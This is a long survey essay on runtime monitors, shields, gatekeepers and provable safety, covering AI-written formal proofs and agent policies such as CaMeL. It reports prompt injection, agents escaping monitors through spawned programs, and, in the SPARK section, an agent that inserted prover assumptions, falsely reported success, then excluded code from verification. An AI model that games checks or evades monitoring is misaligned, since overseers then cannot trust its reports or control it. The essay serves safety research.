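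The robot's distance sensor was off by up to 3 centimetres and detected about 94 per cent of obstacles. Suppose it misses an obstacle 10 centimetres away and reports 200 centimetres of clear floor. The monitor's test for driving then passes, and so does the check on the physical world, because it rejects only distances shorter than the model allows. The theorem still holds, since it assumes correct readings, but the robot may hit the obstacle.

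*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure their state exactly. If a sensor can overestimate distances by at most 0.3 metres, the cart's monitor can require 11.71 metres instead of 11.41. But no such margin can make up for a sensor that misses the wall completely, so engineers would need a second sensor that fails for different reasons. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists later work by the VeriPhy researchers that covers robots following a series of waypoints and a wider range of models.

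### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, so a robot, for example, may have to hit several walls before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs a monitor, called a shield, that prevents unsafe actions during and after learning.

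They compute the shield by solving a game between the agent and its surroundings. The surroundings can do anything a simplified model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. The computer starts with all the states that don't break the specification. It then removes every state from which the surroundings could force the agent out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the set whatever the surroundings do next. The shield allows all such actions and no others.

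Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Like the cart's braking test, the rule is based on what could happen next. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car approaching a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything is visibly wrong.

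The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the simplified model. If something happens in reality that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

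In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) combine ModelPlex with a learning agent and call the method justified speculative control. While measurements match the model, the agent may choose only actions that the monitor approves. They proved that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning if the model is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated car that must follow another car without hitting it or losing it, running each agent's learned policy from 12,848 starting positions. In some tests, random disturbances absent from the model moved the cars closer together.

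| Agent | Training steps | Disturbances | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitor | 1,000 | None | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Without monitor | 1,000 | None | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| With monitor | 100,000 | None | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitor | 100,000 | None | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitor | 100,000 | 5% chance | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitor | 100,000 | 5% chance | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

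The monitor prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem predicts. But even after 100,000 steps, the monitored agent lost the other car when it started from 96 per cent of the starting positions. A car that always braked would also avoid crashes. The agent used a very simple learning method, so the experiment is better evidence for the monitor than for the usefulness of what the agent learned.

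When every action carries some risk, a shield can't ban all risky actions, because the agent would have nothing left to do. Limiting the risk of each action isn't enough, because small risks add up over a shift. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses shields for this situation in Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities.

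### When the floor is wet

The monitor's check is calculated for brakes that slow the cart by 5 m/s². If wet ground cuts this to 4 m/s², the cart needs 14.02 metres before it can safely accelerate, but the monitor still allows acceleration at 11.41 metres. Suppose the cart is 12 metres from the wall. It accelerates for one cycle, reaches 10.2 m/s, and is then 10.99 metres away. Even if it brakes at full force from there, it needs 13.01 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

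A ModelPlex monitor that checked the brakes would detect the problem, because after a tenth of a second of braking the cart's speed would be 9.8 m/s instead of the predicted 9.7. But the cart would then need 12 metres to stop and have only 9.99, so no safe action would be left.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design protects against faulty software, but that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, and the fallback controller may then not work. They propose a version of Simplex for software and physical failures that happen together.

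The simplest precaution for the cart is to assume the worst braking that the floor could cause. If that is 3 m/s², the cart may accelerate only when it has 18.35 metres of room, even on a dry day. *Adaptive shielding via parametric safety proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a less restrictive method, which leaves uncertain quantities as unknowns in the safety proof and lets the shield allow more as the system gathers statistical evidence about them. The cart could start with the 18.35-metre rule and relax it after several test stops. The guarantee would then be probabilistic. It would also rely on the test stops being representative, and stops on a dry floor provide no evidence about a puddle further ahead.

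Researchers disagree about what an agent should do once the model has failed. VeriPhy's program reports the failure and leaves the response to other software, which has no guarantee. Justified speculative control lets the agent try any action, because rules derived from a wrong model may no longer be safe. In the test with disturbances, the monitored car crashed from only five starting positions, but the disturbances changed its position and left its brakes working. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations that the model covers, which reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when disturbances had a 50 per cent chance of occurring. On a wet floor, the cart should keep braking, but letting an agent try any action makes more sense when the usual emergency action might cause the accident.

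### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can check only what has happened so far, which limits the rules it can enforce. Alshiekh and colleagues restrict shields to safety specifications, which are rules that can only be broken within a finite time and in a way that nothing later can undo. "Never touch a wall" is such a rule, but "Charge the battery eventually" is not, because however long the agent has waited, it could still charge the battery later. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that monitors limited to watching a program and stopping it cannot enforce any rule outside this class.

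Designers can often turn a rule that something must eventually happen into a deadline. "Charge within four hours" is a safety specification, and a monitor can enforce it by sending the cart to its dock while there is still time to get there. A monitor that only stops the cart from hitting walls won't ensure progress. If the planner keeps routing the cart through a narrow gap and the monitor stops it each time, the cart could stay there all day without breaking the rule about walls.

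Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also insert or hold back actions. For example, a monitor can hold back the steps of a payment until all of them are ready, then release them together. This works for messages inside a computer, but a moving cart keeps moving while the monitor waits for the planner's next action.

An ordinary monitor also can't enforce secrecy, because that requires comparing several behaviours and a monitor observes only one. But it can enforce a stricter rule, such as "the program that controls the cart's status light may not read the parcel's value". The light then can't reveal the value, provided the program has no other way to get the information.

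### Policies for language-model agents

Many agents based on language models act by calling tools, which are programs that send email, edit files or make payments. A monitor can check each call before the tool runs. AgentSpec (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, lets people write rules for these checks, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might require the agent to ask the user before deleting a file outside its own folder. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and checking the rules took milliseconds.

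Rules about single calls can't stop an agent from being misled by what it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to limit the damage. One language model writes a short program based only on the user's request. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

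Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to Bob at the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has replaced that address with their own. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user to confirm it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for such agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee holds only if the policies and the interpreter are correct. Even then, an attacker's text can make a summary false, because producing a false summary requires no forbidden call.

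These systems enforce rules exactly, but they guarantee less than the cart's monitor does. The braking test comes with a proof that a cart obeying it will not hit the wall, given a model of how the cart moves. Nobody can similarly prove that allowing an agent to email only colleagues prevents harm, because nobody has a model that predicts what colleagues will do with a message. A monitor can still enforce that rule, but people have to judge whether it is enough.

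### Does an open-ended agent have a safe fallback?

The cart's monitor works because stopping is nearly always possible and nearly always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback controller must be able to fly it. One of Sha's examples is a pump that gives a patient more painkiller at the press of a button. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, so the pump must limit the dose itself. Refusing a dose prevents an overdose but may leave the patient in pain, so it is safe only under a specification in which overdose is the greater harm.

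For a software agent, the obvious fallback is to refuse the next tool call. This is safe if stopping does no harm. But an agent that is moving a company's records to a new database may delete the old copy before the new one is finished, and stopping it then would leave the company without a complete copy. The monitor must require a backup before it allows the deletion, just as the cart's monitor must require enough braking distance before it allows acceleration. Each monitor approves an action only if recovery will still be possible afterwards.

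Some actions, such as sending an email, publishing a secret or paying a thief, cannot be reliably undone. The monitor would have to recognise the harm before the agent acts. For an agent with open-ended tasks, this could require predicting how people will respond over weeks or months. Nobody has computed a recoverable region for such an agent or has a model of its surroundings from which to compute one.

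Asking a person to decide works as a fallback only if waiting is safe and the person can recognise a harmful action. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls an hour, a person who must approve each one has 3.6 seconds per call. A monitor could refer only the risky calls to the person, but it would then need a reliable test for risk.

A monitor also can't override an action that doesn't pass through it. One set of wires controls the cart's motors, so engineers can put the monitor there. An agent that can write and run programs has many more ways to act, and it might start a second program that keeps running after the monitor has stopped the first. The risk is real, since the agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 got out through software. The monitor has to cover every way the agent can act, including through any programs it starts.

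Designers can create a fallback by restricting what the agent can do. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of the files in an isolated environment without network access, and a monitor can discard the copy if the work breaks a rule. The agent can then do almost anything inside that environment, and engineers only need to prove that the isolation works and check what leaves the environment. An agent that negotiates contracts or runs a business has to affect people outside the environment as it works, so its designers can't rely on discarding a copy.

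## Can the specification and the environment model be made good enough?

A verified monitor works for the cart because engineers can write a short rule about walls and a simple model of braking. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the open world. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that engineers will soon be able to build AI systems that provably meet human requirements. They consider this the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities, or AGI). Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the wider framework of guaranteed safe AI in 2024.

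Critics doubt that anyone can write the specifications and environment models that such guarantees need. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, lists the two most substantive critiques she knows of. They are Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overclaim.

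### Does a proof need complete physics?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof can cover only a simplified picture of a machine's surroundings. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. If perfect software removed that share of the risk, the failure rate would fall only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

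Omohundro replies that physics is complete enough. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience, at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. But even if Carroll is right, engineers have to measure how a tyre will grip a wet floor, because nobody can calculate it from the equations for particles.

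Omohundro's stronger reply is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For example, if a weight on a spring moves without friction, its energy, E = mv²/2 + kx²/2, never changes, so its distance *x* from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). If the stiffness *k* is 50 newtons per metre and E is 1 joule, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of that point. Friction would only reduce the distance. The margin in the cart's braking proof works in a similar way.

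Engineers can often find such a quantity for a machine they have designed to be simple, but nobody has found one that predicts what a human brain or a large neural network will do. Omohundro accepts that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict, and wants to prove limits on what they can do.

### The cart in a closed warehouse

Dickson also argues that even a perfect model would need impossibly detailed data about its starting point. To predict exactly how a person would react, for example, a system might need a detailed map of that person's brain. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

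The cart needs far less, because a conservative model replaces exact values with limits. Suppose the cart drives at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It stops in 0.2 + 2²/10 = 0.6 metres. Now suppose its speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, its rangefinder by 0.1 metres, and the brakes may manage only 3 m/s². The engineers assume the worst in each case:

0.1 × 2.1 + 2.1²/6 + 0.1 ≈ 1.05 metres.

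Their ignorance costs 45 centimetres of extra room.

The owner of a closed warehouse can also change the surroundings to fit the model, for example by locking the doors while the carts run, keeping the floor dry and bolting down the shelves. Dickson's objections are weak here because the proof needs only a few limits that engineers can measure, though it still depends on the hardware.

The model has to allow for many more situations if people can walk in. A worker walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s covers 1.28 metres in the 0.8 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the cart needs about 2.33 metres to stop before they meet. The proof then shows only that the cart will be stationary when they meet. The cart must pass every shelf very slowly if workers can step out from behind any of them, and even a parked cart isn't safe if a shelf can fall at any moment.

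So many things can happen on a city street that a fully conservative model would probably rule out driving. Dickson expects verification to help make self-driving cars safer, but not to prove that they won't crash. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise dismisses the idea that useful conservative models are feasible. The reader also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if a system really had a guarantee, but this is wrong because every such guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check some of the conditions.

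Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a conservative model of human psychology. A model that allows any reaction to any message is certainly broad enough, but no message is provably harmless under it. An AI system that had to prove its messages harmless could therefore never send one.

### A molecule nobody has seen before

A harder test is a system that must prevent harm from a new molecule, such as a DNA sequence that a customer sends to a synthesis machine. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as hoping to prove that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus will do, a computer would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, while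 a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed to predict which sequences are harmful. In his design, a biosafety board approves sequences and signs each one digitally. The machine makes a sequence *s* only if

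Verify(board's public key, *s*, signature) = true.

This specification covers the machine's own software and involves no biology. Engineers could plausibly prove that the controller never starts work without a valid signature. The guarantee would also depend on the board keeping its private key secret and on hardware that erases its own keys when it detects tampering.

The reply succeeds because it changes what the engineers have to prove. If the molecule is new, the machine won't make it. The board has to judge the molecule from laboratory tests and expert opinion, as people do now, and if it approves something harmful, the proof won't reveal the mistake. Holding back every molecule the board hasn't approved would also delay some useful medicines and keep others from ever being made. If laboratories submitted 10,000 new sequences a week and each took an hour to review, the board would need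 250 full-time reviewers.

The signature check also doesn't cover older machines that lack it. Omohundro expects a dangerous transition in which systems not designed for verification remain open to attack. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Tamper detection helps only if the buyer trusts the factory that installed it. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

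Similar difficulties arise even when only software is involved. To prove that a program never crashes, engineers need its code and a model of the computer. To prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, they also need an exact description of that database, including the bug. If the program is connected to the internet, they would need such a description of every system it might reach. Engineers can therefore prove limits on what a program sends much more easily than limits on what happens afterwards.

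### Limits on the probability of failure

Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero, whereas engineers who model bridges offer only estimates. Martinez Sune answers that the aim is a quantifiable limit on the probability of failure. Supporters have made both kinds of claim. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. But he would ban AGI only if it lacks at least a quantitative safety bound, and he compares this requirement to the rule that drug makers must know how often their products cause side effects.

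The comparison with drugs has a weakness. The side-effect rate comes from trials on people, so it includes effects no scientist had thought of. A limit proved under an environment model covers only what the model allows, so people still have to add *q*, their estimate of the chance that the model is wrong.

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. This is a strong objection to any absolute guarantee, but a conditional one can still be useful, as the cart in the closed warehouse shows.

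Omohundro draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He argues that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to have flaws, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit them. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them for open environments. A powerful adversary would also look for whatever the environment model leaves out.

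Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Goldhaber and Omohundro's summary of their 2024 discussions, also called *Provably Safe AI*, takes as background a forecast that human-level AI is likely by 2027. Omohundro expects AI systems to design verified software and hardware quickly and cheaply. Dickson replies that modelling and measurement are the hardest work, and that AI at the level of a human expert may not speed them up much, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. Easier proofs would help with the cart immediately. They would also help with the signature check for the molecule, but not with the board's decision.

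### Would people use the restricted system?

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he objects to the proposal to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He thinks such tools couldn't compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people would keep using learned systems and would still have to deal with their risks. He also considers the proposal unstable, because someone could easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and sending the answer to a robot.

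Omohundro proposes keeping the learned system but putting a gatekeeper between it and the world. The system must supply a proof with each solution, and the solution takes effect only if the gatekeeper confirms that the proof is valid and that it shows the solution meets the specification. This answers much of the objection about performance wherever a specification exists. It can also stop the loop if the robot itself contains a gatekeeper. An owner who wants faster results could still connect the same AI to an unguarded robot, so the scheme also needs laws or controls on hardware.

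Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to study threats directly and ask why each one would or wouldn't be a problem. For the cart, this would be much of the work of writing a specification and a model. A proof shows that the controller handles every case the engineers wrote down, but it can't identify threats they failed to consider.

### Rice's theorem

A gatekeeper also faces mathematical limits, even with a perfect specification. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as never opening the loading door. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

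The proof uses the halting problem. Let Z be a program that runs for ever and does nothing visible. Suppose Z has the property, and choose some program Q that lacks it. For any program M, build a new program R that does the following:

1. Run M without showing any output.
2. If M stops, behave exactly like Q.

If M never stops, R behaves like Z and has the property. If M stops, R behaves like Q and lacks it. An algorithm that could always determine whether R has the property could therefore always determine whether M stops, which is impossible. If Z lacks the property, the same argument works with a Q that has it.

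### What finite evidence can establish

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies similar reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may accept or reject a program only on the basis of a certificate, which is finite, machine-checkable evidence. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
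|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The certificate of a violation is the number of the step at which the program performs the forbidden operation. Watching a program behave well for a million steps doesn't show that it always will. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 up and open the loading door if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, though there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

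Secrecy is harder because even a leak may have no certificate. If one version of the output has more entries than the other, the missing entries may never appear in the shorter one, or they may just appear later.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A gatekeeper whose rules never approve an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is as long as the gatekeeper's checking code plus a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each added about 940 characters.

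A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But any checker that is always right must take close to the full time on some programs. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

These difficult programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among those he could classify, a 128-step test caught every violation. Programs that a capable AI system wrote to get past a gatekeeper could be very different.

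### Two arguments about complexity and trust

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a broader conclusion than his proof supports. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. Here *x* records an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must obey. Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory, once *n* is large enough, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

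"*x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) > *n*".

If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find one of these statements and print its *x*. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so K(*x*) would be smaller than *n*, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a case complies without proving that it is complex. Suppose the policy is that the cart's speed command must be at most 2 m/s, and *x* includes a camera image made of a million random pixels. K(*x*) is huge, but a verifier can prove compliance for any image by comparing the speed command with 2 m/s, even though it can't prove that the most complex images are complex.

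*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. In the paper, a system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which people have a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, program G runs a verifier to check whether G always stops. If the verifier confirms that it does, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. A safe verifier therefore can't confirm that G always stops, so G does stop. People who trust the verifier can follow this two-line proof, but the verifier can't give the correct answer.

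The people's proof assumes that the verifier is safe, but the verifier can't assume its own safety without running into the difficulty behind Löb's theorem. A second verifier that assumes the first is safe could certify G, though there would be a similar program that it couldn't certify. The theorem limits any single verifier, but running a warehouse doesn't require the program that the verifier can't certify.

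### Building a program together with its proof

The valid results show that for every sound gatekeeper of the kind they describe, there is some safe program it can't certify. These results, like Nayebi's about corrigibility, don't stop engineers from certifying a particular program. Omohundro makes this point about the halting problem. He doesn't need to verify software in general, because he proposes to design software that people can verify.

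Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition for when a gatekeeper can do its job. Let O be the programs it must admit, P all the programs that obey the rule, and A the ones it actually admits. It needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

with an A that it can check. If O contains every safe program, this is impossible. If O contains only programs that come with proofs, the gatekeeper can check each proof and admit those programs. This method is called proof-carrying code. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs that extend an operating-system kernel, also admits only the ones it can prove safe.

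Suppose the cart's planner searches until it finds a route. Proving that the search always finishes could require difficult mathematics about every possible map. The engineers can instead limit the search to 1,000 rounds and have the cart brake if no route has been found. Provided each round finishes, the whole search clearly does too. But the cart will sometimes stop when a longer search would have found a route.

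Besides that lost performance, designing for proof has another drawback, which is that the gatekeeper rejects safe programs that lack a certificate. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude rule that admitted only models with no forbidden operation. It accepted 72 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47 per cent of those with five. Better checkers would accept more but take more work. Someone also has to find each proof, and no computable formula can predict how long the search will take in every case.

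Rewriting a rule can reduce these difficulties. Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as recording an approval before it changes any file. A finite record can then establish compliance. But a program can meet such a rule and still cause harm later. The forbidden operation in his theorems is also a specified event, so a program with a proof about that operation may still be dangerous if the specification forbids the wrong event.

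### Learning the environment model from data

If people can't write a good enough model, an agent might learn one and measure its error. The amount of relevant data then limits what a proof can establish. Suppose the cart has made 3,000 trips along the main corridor without meeting a forklift. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance of meeting one on a trip is below 0.1 per cent, provided future trips resemble past ones. After three trips along a shortcut without meeting a forklift, the upper bound is 63 per cent. With no trips, there are no data from which to calculate a bound.

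A low average error can hide the problem. If one training trip in 1,000 used the shortcut, a model with an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be perfect in the corridor and completely wrong about the shortcut. The planner may then use the shortcut on every trip because the model predicts it is fast and safe.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly classes 1 per cent of dangerous routes as safe, and a warehouse has 50 dangerous routes that are faster than any safe one. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the model classes at least one of these routes as safe, and a planner seeking the fastest route will then choose one of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions alone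 don't establish safety. A model trained to predict rewards may also discard details that matter for safety, such as the location of a hidden obstacle, if they rarely affect the reward.

Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement. The agent keeps every model that is plausible given its data and adopts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. After three trips along the shortcut, some of these models still contain a forklift, so the cart stays in the corridor. The method needs a lot of data and so far works mainly for problems small enough to store in a table. According to Delgrange, recent work has extended the theorems to deep neural networks but has not produced a practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions.

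Each of these bounds needs a further assumption to cover conditions outside the data. The 2025 adaptive shields from Feng, Zhu and colleagues learn unknown quantities but rely on equations that people wrote in advance. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds from the same year apply only if the real environment belongs to the class of models the agent considers.

An assumption can extend a bound well beyond the tested conditions if it is true. Suppose engineers have tested the cart's brakes at 10 °C and above, and found that they always slow it by at least 4 m/s². If the engineers assume that braking weakens by at most 0.05 m/s² for each degree of cooling, they can conclude that the cart will still brake at 3.5 m/s² or more at 0 °C. But a damp floor can freeze at that temperature, and tests in a warm warehouse would not have shown how slippery it would become. A monitor with a thermometer could stop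 the carts below 10 °C, which avoids relying on the untested assumption but may close the warehouse for much of the winter.

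## Has AI-written proof made full verification affordable?

Engineers used to verify only a few exceptional programs because people had to write the proofs. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which hardly any maker of warehouse carts could afford. AI agents can now write many such proofs, and several projects from 2026 indicate roughly how much labor this saves.

### Why people can accept a proof from an untrusted program

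Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Similarly, finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work, whoever suggested them. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A proof kernel checks every step, so an AI agent's mistakes can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

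People still have to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem. An agent that has to prove that the cart never touches a wall could add the assumption that the cart's speed is zero. The kernel would accept the proof because the altered theorem is true, but the proof wouldn't cover a moving cart. A project therefore has to settle the statement before the agent starts, and check that the proof adds no axioms and leaves no steps unproved.

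Bugs in the kernel may also matter more than they used to. A person writing a proof by hand is unlikely to exploit one by accident, but the risk is higher with an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes. ARIA's call lists proof-checking software among the targets for teams to verify.

When Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 operating system, they let agents write the specifications of individual kernel functions. Many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked in parallel and shared notes on failed approaches. If two agents described the same function in incompatible ways, the proof of the main theorem no longer passed. People therefore need to review the main theorem and its assumptions, but not every specification used to prove it.

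### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The software includes encryption algorithms, network protocols and a messaging client. The agents, first OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, worked from published standards. They wrote the code, the tests and the contracts, which state what each procedure requires and guarantees.

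A tool called GNATprove turned the code and contracts into proof obligations, formulas that must hold for every input, and passed them to automatic solvers. When an obligation failed, the agent received an error message and tried again. A human supervisor chose between designs and reviewed the results but wrote no contracts or proofs.

The collection has about 78,000 lines of code, and all 49,280 proof obligations passed. About a tenth of the obligations concern a lookup table that a person wrote. Two obligations were too hard for the solvers, so the agent proved them in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks proofs with a small kernel. For nearly all the others, people have to trust GNATprove and its solvers, which are large programs.

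The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much was proved. GNATprove showed that several components compute the right results, including the hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function. For the network protocols and the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, it generally showed only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. A cart controller with only that kind of proof would have no run-time errors but could still drive the cart into a wall.

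Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and verify a comparable version of FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant algorithm. The agents' version took about six hours of human supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on reviews and on developing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

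Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It involves one developer and one algorithm, and both proofs covered only run-time errors, so it provides little evidence about how much agents would save on a proof of full correctness like seL4's. Still, FrodoKEM and two other projects together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees.

### Errors that passed every proof

One of those projects was an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Two computers that use SSH derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order: a shared secret *K*, a hash *H* of their opening exchange, a letter *X* that distinguishes the keys, and a session identifier. The agent swapped two of them:

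- standard: hash(*K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier)
- agent's version: hash(*K*, *X*, *H*, session identifier)

Every proof obligation passed because none of them concerned the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also seemed to work because it doesn't depend on these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the faulty program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without errors, so only a test against independent software or published values could have revealed the mistake.

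The FrodoKEM code had a different error. It packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs passed, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest version. The test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another algorithm, it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. In the cart's program, the equivalent would be a line making the prover assume that the nearest obstacle is always more than 50 centimetres away. A human reviewer noticed what the agent had done. After Philipp prohibited it, the agent excluded many parts of the code from verification instead. An automatic ban on such exclusions wouldn't work, because code that communicates with the network sometimes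 needs them.

Even where the specification was right, the proofs covered only the source code. An unverified compiler, GNAT/GCC, translated it into machine code. Philipp tested whether the encryption code leaks secrets through its timing, but did not prove that it doesn't.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. An agent that swapped two fields would then be unable to prove that its program met the specification. This would help with protocols like SSH, where thousands of programs follow one standard. But a warehouse owner would still have to work out which behaviour is acceptable there.

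### From an application to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that went further towards the hardware. Hickey, a formal methods specialist, directed five long-running Claude agents for five weeks using consumer subscriptions. The agents spent much of that time on number theory and built a computer system in seven days. The system consists of a compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor and a network switch. On 10 August 2026, Hickey submitted the chip design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures small designs together on shared chips.

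Different tools checked different links between the specification and the circuit.

| Link | Check |
|---|---|
| From the specification to design files generated in Lean | Lean's proof kernel |
| From those files to Verilog, the language that chip-design tools read | SAT-based equivalence check |
| From Verilog to a circuit of logic gates | SAT-based equivalence check |

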